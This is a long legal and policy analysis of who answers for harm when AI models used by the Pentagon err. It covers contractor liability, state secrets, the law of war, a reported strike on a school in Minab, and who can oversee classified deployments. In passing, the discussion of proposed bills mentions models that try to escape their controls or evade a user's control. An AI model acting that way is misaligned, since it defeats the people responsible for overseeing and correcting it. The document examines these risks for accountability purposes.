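| *Feres* | Claims by service members for injuries connected with their service | A soldier hurt after an AI agent sends a convoy down a mined road |

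In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court held that the discretionary-function exception does not apply when an employee ignores a rule prescribing exactly what to do. Suppose an AI agent at an Army depot sends out a truck that is overdue for new brakes, and the truck hits a cyclist. Her claim would be much stronger if a binding rule required somebody to check the agent's schedule. She might well find no such rule, because the Pentagon's guidance on how well models should perform is mostly voluntary, which makes the Pentagon harder to sue.

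The Act does not cover contractors' negligence either. If the agent missed the brakes because an integrator had connected it to the wrong database, the cyclist would probably have to sue the integrator.

### A helicopter hatch and a stock model

The main defence for military suppliers comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot survived a crash into the sea but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The Pentagon's contract required a hatch that opened outward. Since nobody could sue the government for choosing that design, the Supreme Court reasoned, a state jury should not be able to punish the company for following it. A supplier can use this defence if it meets three conditions:

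1. The government approved "reasonably precise specifications" for the equipment.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The first condition is hard for a frontier model to meet, because a lab trains it for millions of ordinary customers and the Pentagon buys roughly the same model. In *Boyle*, the U.S. Supreme Court discussed a government that orders stock helicopters by model number, and concluded that it has no real interest in how their hatches open. The Court repeated the point in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), saying that the defence generally fails for a "stock model" or where the specifications did not address the defect.

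Even detailed requirements might not protect the lab from liability. *Boyle* gives the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build it. State law can still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer could include it and provide the specified cooling. A contract that requires a model to summarise reports with 95% accuracy is similar, because it sets a result and leaves the training to the lab.

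Claude Gov is a harder case, because Anthropic adapted it for government customers and made it refuse less. If somebody sued because the model had answered a request it should have refused, Anthropic could argue that the government had asked for that behaviour. But Anthropic decided how to make the change, and a general wish for fewer refusals is a vague specification. The defence would probably fail if Claude Gov invented a shipping record, because the Pentagon had not asked for that behaviour.

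A lab might have a stronger defense if it relied on the Pentagon's tests. In *Lewis v. Babcock Industries* (1993), a federal appeals court protected the maker of an aircraft cable because the Air Force had reordered it after learning of the alleged defect. By the same reasoning, if the Pentagon's evaluations showed that a model confused schools with barracks and an official installed it anyway, the lab could argue that the government had approved the model with that flaw. The lab would need to show that officials knew about that particular flaw. Knowing that language models make mistakes in general is unlikely to be enough.

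Under the third condition, a lab that hides a known fault loses the defence, so labs have a financial reason to report odd behaviour promptly, even without the reporting laws now before Congress.

An integrator such as Palantir may be better protected than the labs. If military officers approved the design of a targeting screen in detail, a complaint about that screen looks much like the complaint about the hatch.

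A victim who defeats this defence still has to show that the company broke a duty under state law and that the breach caused the injury. Courts are only beginning to decide whether an AI model counts as a "product", whose maker can be liable for a defective design. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a family pursue product claims over a chatbot made by Character.AI. A lab could also argue that an officer's approval of a strike, rather than the model's summary, was the real cause of the deaths.

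### What *Hencely* changed

Until April 2026, a company whose technology the military used in combat could often end a lawsuit before anyone examined those questions. The leading case was *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), brought by Iraqis who alleged that contractors' interpreters and interrogators had abused them at Abu Ghraib and other prisons. The D.C. Circuit ruled that federal law blocked, or pre-empted, their state-law claims because the contractors were part of combat activities that remained under military command. The court drew this rule from the combatant-activities exception, although Congress wrote that exception for the government.

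*Hencely* began with a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative employed on the base, built a bomb there with tools he did not need for his job. The attack killed five people and wounded 17, including Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted Nayeb. The Army found the contractor Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise Nayeb as its contract and the base's rules required. Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law. The lower courts threw out his case under a rule like the one in *Saleh*.

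The U.S. Supreme Court revived the suit against Fluor by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that neither the Constitution nor any statute gives contractors blanket protection for what they do in a war zone. A contractor can block a claim when it merely carried out the military's decision, but the Court held that Fluor could not do so for conduct the military had neither ordered nor authorised. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) describes the ruling as a switch from a categorical rule to an inquiry into the contractor's actual conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the ruling also overrides the D.C. Circuit's and Third Circuit's versions of the old rule.

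Whether a lawsuit against an AI company can go ahead now depends heavily on how the victim frames the claim. A claim that the Pentagon should not have bombed a building challenges a military decision and would probably fail against any defendant. But a victim could instead claim that a lab knew its model invented details in long summaries and sold it without a warning. That claim could go ahead because it concerns the lab's own conduct, and the Pentagon did not order the lab to keep quiet.

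Under the ruling, a lab that controls its own filters also takes on more legal risk. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the filters around its model. If one of those filters blocked a warning about incoming drones and soldiers died, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the military had made the decision. *Feres* would bar the soldiers' families from suing the government, so OpenAI would be an obvious defendant. A lab would have a better defence if it let Pentagon officials set the filter, but it would give up some control over how its model is used.

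In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that such trials would put the military's judgements before state juries. Fluor had said it would blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base, which could mean demanding sensitive documents and questioning commanders under oath. An AI company would probably also blame the military, arguing that officers ignored its warnings or gave its model bad data. The majority fairly replied that Congress can protect contractors whenever it wants to. It has done so for companies that carried out nuclear weapons tests. But Alito seems right about how the trials would go.

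### Proving a case with secret evidence

To show that a model on a secret network caused an injury, a victim would need the prompt, the answer and the log of who approved what. The government can withhold all of this under the state secrets privilege.

The modern rule on the state secrets privilege comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows sued over the crash of a B-29 bomber that had been testing secret electronic equipment, and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it. Under the Court's rule, the head of the department must personally claim the privilege, and a judge must be satisfied that disclosure poses a reasonable danger to national security. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment. The case is a good reason to be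 wary of the government's claims about what a secret file contains.

The state secrets privilege can also end a suit between private parties. Five men who said the CIA had sent them abroad to be tortured sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, for planning the flights. The government intervened, and in 2010 an appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five. The privilege can apply even after the press has reported the information. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government stop two former CIA contractors from confirming the location of a secret prison, although journalists had already identified the country. So even if newspapers reported that ChatGPT had picked a target, a court might not let OpenAI's engineers confirm it.

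Secrecy may also prevent the lab from proving that it was not at fault. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had cancelled a stealth aircraft and demanded about $1.35 billion back from the manufacturers. They blamed the delays on the Navy's failure to share what it knew about stealth technology, but the courts could not test that defence without exposing secrets. The Supreme Court granted neither side's claim, so the manufacturers kept the $1.35 billion but could not collect the further money they sought. If the Pentagon and a lab blamed each other for a failure on a classified network, whichever side held the money might keep it. A lab should therefore prefer to be paid in advance, while the Pentagon should prefer to pay after testing.

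### Dividing the loss between lab and Pentagon

AI companies' ordinary business terms usually cap the damages a customer can claim, often at about a year's fees. The wording OpenAI has published from its Pentagon agreement contains no such cap, but the released documents are incomplete. Such a cap would have been very small under OpenAI's 2025 deal, because the Pentagon had committed only $2 million to it by the following March. The cap would bind only the Pentagon, so an injured cyclist who had never agreed to OpenAI's terms could still sue for the full cost of her injuries.

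A lab facing a large claim from an outsider might want the government to pay it, but the government generally cannot promise to do so. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided, and an open-ended indemnity could cost any amount. Courts will not infer such a promise either. Makers of the herbicide Agent Orange paid into a $180 million settlement with Vietnam veterans, and two of them asked the government to reimburse their costs. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), although the government had specified the chemical and compelled the companies to supply it.

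The main way round this is Public Law 85-804, a 1958 law that lets senior officials indemnify defence contractors against "unusually hazardous" risks. The government has used it to cover risks from products such as rocket fuel, nuclear material and vaccines. A lab could ask for similar cover for a model that helps to choose targets. The procurement rules require applicants to identify the hazards and explain how they could lead to claims, so the lab would have to tell the Pentagon in writing how its model might cause deaths. That document would be valuable to an investigator, which might make the lab's lawyers reluctant to apply.

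The SAFETY Act of 2002 offers less protection. It limits the liability of companies whose anti-terrorism products the Department of Homeland Security has approved, but only for claims arising from an act of terrorism. It could help a lab whose model failed to spot a bomber at an American airport, but it would not cover claims over an American missile that hit the wrong building.

The government's strongest financial remedy against a lab is the False Claims Act. Under the Act, a company that knowingly deceives the government to get paid owes three times the loss plus penalties, and an employee who exposes the fraud can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. In 2025 Raytheon and a related company paid $8.4 million to settle allegations that they had not met cybersecurity requirements in Pentagon contracts.

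If a lab told the Pentagon that its filters blocked 95% of attempts to make a model leak data, when its own tests showed 60%, that could be fraud under the False Claims Act. But the false statement must be material, meaning that it matters to the government's decision to pay. Under *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), evidence that the government knew the truth and kept paying weighs heavily against materiality. A false claim about a filter that enforces the lab's own red lines might fail this test, because the Pentagon has told its staff to seek models without such limits and would probably have paid anyway. The Act would therefore do much more to protect safeguards that the Pentagon wants than safeguards that only the lab wants. Any money recovered would go to the government and the whistleblower, not to anyone the model injured.

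### Commanders and the law of war

If neither the government nor the company pays, the state can still discipline or prosecute its own people. The law of war places its duties on humans, so an officer cannot transfer them to Claude or Maven. An officer planning an attack must take feasible precautions to verify that the target is military. Under the Pentagon's manual, as revised in 2023, commanders are to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. Courts and investigators judge the decision by what the officer knew or should have found out at the time, so an honest mistake can be lawful.

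Command responsibility, a separate and narrower doctrine, makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A language model is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so a wrong answer from one does not by itself trigger the doctrine. A prosecutor would have to show that a subordinate committed a crime while using the model, or that the commander personally broke the law.

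The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before fielding. The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 may have changed this wording.

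The 2023 directive has a large gap for language models. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A system that recommends a building to an officer, who then approves the strike, falls outside that definition even if the officer approves every recommendation within seconds, so it could go into use without the senior review.

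### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

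The evidence that the missile was American is strong. Shalev reports that in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump had first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't sure, then said he would accept the inquiry's results, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

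The school was also identifiable. It stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. Air Force Times reports that the school was active on social media and had a website.

The military was using AI in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, Maven helped to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. That does not establish that Maven picked this target or that a language model was involved.

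Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials. Central Command reportedly used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the note never reached the strike's planners and the military's systems did not share data properly. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

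Reports about Maven became more damaging in the autumn. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says an unreleased Pentagon review named reliance on Palantir's AI as a contributing cause, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. The article's headline mentions only AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also lists AI-assisted targeting among the causes the Pentagon's investigation found. David Petraeus, a retired general with no stated role in the inquiry, believes a human made the final decision.

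*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the base was probably a "deliberate target" on a list that people had compiled over decades. Human reviewers should have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They could have used computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anybody did. An internet search would also have shown the school.

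These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People may have put a stale entry in a database, Maven may then have recommended it, and other people may have approved it without checking. If the platform also displayed a warning that the data was old, Palantir's software worked at least in part, but it would still be unclear why its design let anyone proceed without responding to the warning. Albergotti's sources spoke in March, before investigators had finished, so the later reports deserve more weight on Maven.

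Claude's part is even less certain. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder says that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but that figure may be the output of the whole system. Even Amodei did not know whether Claude had played a part in this strike. Claude may not have been the only language model involved in the war. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government said in a lawsuit that it had used xAI's Grok to enable strikes on Iran. No public evidence shows that any language model processed information about the school.

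The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings. Central Command received them in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Cooper said on 19 May the inquiry was "coming to an end". Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to an October Bloomberg report cited in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) by Crust News, a site hostile to the administration. O'Connor found that the Pentagon had still published nothing by 26 November.

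### What could a parent in Minab do?

American courts have dealt with a very similar case. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed the claims against the government under the combatant-activities exception and extended the same protection to the companies.

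A parent from Minab would meet these obstacles today.

| Route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Sue the United States | The combatant-activities and foreign-country exceptions each block the claim |
| Claim under the Foreign Claims Act, which pays for some damage by US forces abroad | It excludes combat |
| Sue Palantir | The parent must show that a fault in Maven, and not the military's own decision, caused the strike |
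| Sue a lab | Nobody has shown publicly that its model was involved |
| Go to an international court | The International Court of Justice hears only states, and neither country has joined the International Criminal Court |

*Hencely* improves the parent's chances against Palantir. The part of *Koohi* that protected the Aegis companies relied on the kind of reasoning the Supreme Court has now rejected, so Palantir could no longer count on an early dismissal just because the deaths occurred in combat. Palantir could still argue that officers specified the relevant features, that the choice of target was a political question unfit for a court, or that Iranian law applied. The government could also claim that Maven's logs were state secrets, which alone might end the case.

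The families of those on Flight 655 eventually received money. In 1996, almost eight years after the plane was shot down, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, as part of a settlement with Iran and without admitting liability.

Criminal responsibility looks no more promising. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and investigators wrote to Washington three times without a reply, according to Shalev. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Neither body can try an American officer. The nearest American precedent is the 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members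 but charged none with a crime, because it concluded that they had not known they were attacking a hospital.

### Is there an accountability gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers could not predict what it would do, the commander could not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Language models seem to make responsibility even harder to assign, because a lab, a cloud host, an integrator and an intelligence agency may all have contributed to one wrong answer.

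Military lawyers commonly reply that a human chose to use the system and remains responsible for the attack. This is largely right for a tool like Maven, which recommends targets to people. If the reports about Minab are accurate, there are many people to question, including whoever left the old entry in the database, whoever dismissed the warnings and whoever cut the civilian-harm staff. The use of software doesn't make their decisions impossible to explain.

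But it is often too quick to say that a human is responsible. People tend to cite command responsibility, which requires a crime by a subordinate, and an honest mistake usually isn't a crime. The officer who clicks "approve" may also have had no realistic chance of catching the error. O'Connor reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 20 officers had each worked 12 hours to review 1,000 targets in that time, they would have had about 14 minutes per target. This isn't an estimate of what happened, because many first-day targets had probably been reviewed earlier. But forces can rely less on earlier review as a war goes on, and the total reached 13,000 targets within a month.

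Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that such short reviews make meaningful human control increasingly difficult. *The Business of Military AI* by Toh and Ayoub (2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, adds that operators may defer too readily to a system's recommendations, and that the Pentagon has sharply reduced its work on testing weapons and assessing risks to civilians. It would be unfair to blame only an officer in that position. More of the blame belongs to the senior people who set the pace and removed the checks, and they are the least likely to face an inquiry into a single strike.

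The accountability gap, then, is more about enforcement and compensation than a lack of anyone to blame. The Pentagon investigates itself, decides whether to publish the result and can keep the evidence out of court. A commander who relied sensibly on a well-tested model may also have done nothing wrong. Even a perfect inquiry would then find nobody to punish, though the dead child's family would still have suffered the loss.

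In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed making states pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when nobody had committed a crime. This would work just as well for AI that only recommends targets. States would resist it because it would raise the cost of fighting and might reward an enemy who hides among civilians. But a family could seek payment without Maven's logs or proof of whether Claude, Palantir or a tired analyst made the mistake. In Minab, the parents would have to show that an American missile hit the school.

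## Who outside the deal can check it?

Compensation would not explain why the missile hit the school in Minab, but several American institutions outside the AI contracts could investigate that or any other failure on a classified network. Those allowed to see classified information mostly rely on the president's officials to provide it, while newspapers are independent of those officials but have no right to see it.

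| Body | What it may see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and armed services committees | Classified briefings and files, mostly those the executive provides | Testimony and papers, usually only if the majority party agrees |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Classified records, through cleared staff | Agency records, with some exceptions for intelligence |
| Pentagon's inspector general | Most Pentagon records | Documents and testimony from contractors |
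| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models that labs submit for testing | Nothing |
| Courts | Evidence in a case, in private if necessary | Relevant evidence, unless the state secrets privilege applies |
| Press | Leaks and released records | Some unclassified records, by suing |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever their own work shows them | Nothing |

### Congress and its auditors

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, although their staff do. By law, the president must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The armed services committees write the annual defence policy act, which can require a report or restrict a programme.

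A committee willing to spend years investigating a secret programme can learn a great deal. Staff of the Senate intelligence committee reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records on the agency's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects, and the committee published a summary of about 500 pages in 2014. During the inquiry, CIA employees improperly searched a computer drive the staff were using, and the agency's director later apologised.

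Congress has mostly asked for reports on military AI. A 2023 law gives the Pentagon 30 days to tell the defence committees about any change to its directive on autonomous weapons, so the committees should learn of any update that follows Trump's June order. A 2024 law requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither law covers Maven when it recommends a target that an officer then approves. Congress ordered a broader framework for assessing AI models in the 2026 defence act, but a Pentagon team will write it and carry out the assessments.

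The committees may not know which systems to ask about. Toh and Ayoub found that even basic information about the Pentagon's AI is often hidden from Congress and the public. The military keeps its AI inventories secret, though its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023. Toh and Ayoub also question whether the Pentagon itself can get enough data from its suppliers to check proprietary systems.

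In March, Senator Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, called for a bipartisan investigation of the Minab strike, Poulson reported. Senators in the minority cannot normally issue subpoenas on their own, but Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). New committee chairs could then subpoena the Pentagon's findings. If an official refused to comply, the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, so Congress might have to sue or withhold money instead.

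GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not over activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. That exception could cover much of what an analyst does with ChatGPT. GAO's published work has focused on management. In 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. Its 2025 report on other transaction agreements (OTAs) dealt with costs and record-keeping, and an auditor could follow up on both reports without testing a model.

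The Pentagon's inspector general is better placed to investigate a particular failure. Investigators could take the prompt and answer from the Pentagon's logs and subpoena test results from the lab to see whether it already knew of the fault. In January 2022, the office published an evaluation of how staff had monitored and managed the contracts for Project Maven, a military AI program.

The Secretary of Defense can stop the department's inspector general from investigating operational plans, intelligence and some other sensitive matters, but he must explain his reasons to Congress. He can also decline an interview, as Hegseth did in 2025 when the office examined his use of the Signal messaging app to discuss strikes on Yemen. Investigators had to rely partly on messages that *The Atlantic* had published. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general, along with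 more than a dozen at other agencies. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

Congress also gets fewer test results than it used to. The Pentagon's operational test office reports to Congress every year on whether major weapons work. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff of 94 by about half.

### The government's model testers

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has the technical skill that auditors and congressional staff often lack. Frontier labs have partnered with it to evaluate models before release, according to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*. No statute lets CAISI require labs to submit models, though Hashim and colleagues suggest the administration's current approach amounts to requiring approval before release.

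An executive order of June 2026 added a classified government assessment of frontier models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). One of the fellowship's projects is a proposal to strengthen it with independent assessment and published criteria for choosing "trusted partners". Published criteria would help, because outsiders learn very little from being told that a model has passed a secret test.

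Tests before release can show whether a model helps people build weapons or tries to escape its controls, but not what happens after an integrator connects it to an old target database. To check that, CAISI's testers would need the Pentagon to give them access to the finished system.

### Courts, reporters and public records

Judges can read classified evidence in private, and much of what the public knows about Claude Gov comes from Anthropic's lawsuit in California. But a judge cannot open an investigation. Someone with a concrete injury has to sue, which is difficult when the injury is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and activists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. An American whose phone records had passed through ChatGPT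 on a secret network would have the same problem.

Reporters don't have to show an injury to investigate, as plaintiffs do to sue, and they have told the public far more about Minab than the Pentagon has. But they depend heavily on officials who are willing to talk. In October 2025 most major news organisations gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new restrictions on seeking information that officials had not authorised for release.

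Reporters can also use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for an agency's records. The agency normally has 20 working days to answer but often takes much longer, in which case the requester may sue. Two of FOIA's exemptions are especially important for classified AI.

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. A judge may inspect the document but will usually accept a detailed sworn explanation from an official. This exemption would almost certainly protect the prompts and answers on a secret network.

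Exemption 4 covers companies' trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Companies once had to show that disclosure would probably cause them substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). Information now counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A lab could easily say this about its prices, test results or filter design.

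Documents that companies submit for OTAs have extra protection. The Pentagon can withhold a company's proposal, and business plans and technical information submitted in confidence, for five years after receiving them. For the July 2025 deals, that protection lasts until about the middle of 2030. It does not cover the signed agreement itself, so a requester can still ask for that.

But the requester first has to know that the agreement exists. According to Poulson, OTAs do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending website. Another federal database did list many of them, but in late February 2026 its website began redirecting visitors to a system that requires an account. Poulson thinks these gaps partly explain why almost nobody noticed OpenAI's contract with US Cyber Command. The only earlier discussion he found was a LinkedIn post by a procurement-analysis company.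 In March, the databases also still contained two fake $1 subcontracts for OpenAI, which a security researcher had inserted to demonstrate a weakness.

The Intercept got the contract papers by suing, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Its article appeared in September 2026, 14 months after the original deals and more than six months after OpenAI's amendment for classified networks. By then, ChatGPT was in use in Maven. The government redacted new deliverables, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, and had not yet handed over all the papers.

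The lawsuit was still worthwhile because it revealed to outsiders that OpenAI's amendment has an oversight section. But requests for records work best on documents that change slowly, such as contracts. If the military meets Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, it could replace a model a dozen times while a requester waits for records about the first one.

### Whistleblowers

An engineer who sees a model misused inside an enclave has several lawful ways to report it. If the matter involves intelligence, she can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the agency's head has seven days to pass the complaint to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the engineer can go to the committees herself, but she must first tell the agency's head and follow instructions on contacting the committees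 securely.

Another law protects employees of Pentagon contractors from reprisals when they report problems to an inspector general, Congress, GAO or a responsible manager at their own company. The problems it covers are breaches of law related to a contract, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, and a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A model that kept mistaking schools for barracks could fit the last category. A lawful search through Americans' purchased data might fit none of them, even if the lab had publicly said it would not allow such searches. The law refers to contracts and grants, so a lab might also argue that it does not cover work under an OTA.

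Her bigger worry would be losing her clearance, because without it she could not do the job even if OpenAI wanted to keep her. Under *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts rarely second-guess the government's decision to deny or revoke a clearance. Agencies may not revoke one as punishment for a lawful report, but that motive is hard to prove. Courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence for leaking classified details to a newspaper.

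These protections are more useful for reporting crimes than bad models. An engineer who thinks ChatGPT's summaries are unreliable may have no illegal act to report, and an inspector general's office may have nobody who can tell whether she is right.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The accord had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced some on 3 December.

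By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

None of these commitments mentions classified deployments or clearances for the auditors. An auditing firm and its staff would need clearances, and the agency using the model would have to let them see it. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months. A firm that already does classified work could start sooner, but it might be reluctant to criticise the Pentagon if the Pentagon was also its customer.

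Security clearances alone would not give an auditor enough access, because the lab hires the auditor and can share only its own records. For a model like Claude Gov, those records largely end when the lab delivers the model. The government, the cloud host and the integrator hold the other records. Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle have not signed the accord, so an auditor could not rely on it for access to their logs.

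Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael is one of its vice chairs. They could probably get auditors into an enclave faster than anyone else. But Clayton oversees agencies that use these models, and Michael led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. An auditor who relied on them for access would be independent of the lab but would still depend on the government, which is the lab's customer.

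It is also unclear what the auditors would measure. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's June critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, argues that third-party audits and several other requirements depend on methods that do not exist yet. Auditors can still check simpler things, such as whether a lab ran the tests it promised.

### Would the three AI bills reach the government's own use?

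Three proposals in Congress, none of them law as of early December, would turn some of these promises into legal duties. All three could affect a model before the government receives it, but they appear to have much less effect inside an enclave.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led, went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a lab to publish a report on the risks of each new or substantially modified frontier model it deploys. If the deployment is confidential for national security reasons, the lab could delay publication but would have to send the report to the Commerce Department by the day of deployment. An official outside the Pentagon would therefore have a risk assessment of a model like Claude Gov.

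The July text has little force after a model is delivered. Like California's SB 53, it excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The largest labs would have to hire licensed verifiers and give them access to records, staff and systems, but the Pentagon would not. The Commerce Department could issue emergency orders against a developer (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Such an order could stop a lab from delivering more copies, but it would not require a commander to turn off the copy already installed.

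Two details of the bill could still help outsiders. First, its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of "a user", and the Pentagon is a user. If an AI agent escaped a military network and did enormous damage, the government could hardly call that its own lawful activity. Second, verifiers would have to report any material limit on their access, so a verifier who could not examine a classified deployment would have to tell the Commerce Department in writing. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the wording on these points may have changed.

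Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a lab to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. If the Pentagon bought the public version of ChatGPT, that version would already have approval. A model built only for the government might not need approval, because giving it to one secret customer might not count as a release.

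Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the labs to test models before internal or external deployment. Delivery to the Pentagon looks like external deployment, so the evaluators would probably test the model first. As government staff, they should also get security clearances more easily than a private firm's employees. But nothing in Hashim and colleagues' account suggests that the evaluators could keep testing the model once it is on the classified network.

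The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That might cover a military AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers. It is less likely to cover a strike that an officer approved, because the officer intended the strike even if the model's advice was wrong. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

### Secrecy, elections and independent checks

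The case for keeping outsiders away is serious. Every additional person who reads a list of a targeting model's failures might leak it to an enemy. Edward Snowden, who copied a huge number of National Security Agency (NSA) files in 2013, was a cleared employee of a private contractor.

Supporters of secrecy can also object to outside auditors on democratic grounds, since voters elect the president and Congress but not the auditors. If a private firm could delay a military system because it disliked the test results, it would have a say over national defence that voters never gave it. On this view, the intelligence committees exist so that a few elected people can ask the questions the public cannot.

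The same NSA affair shows where that arrangement can fail. The agency had been collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, which the intelligence committees knew and a secret court had approved. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans, and the director said no. Wyden knew this was false but could not say so publicly without revealing classified information. Two years later, after Snowden's leak had made a lawsuit possible, an appeals court held that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised.

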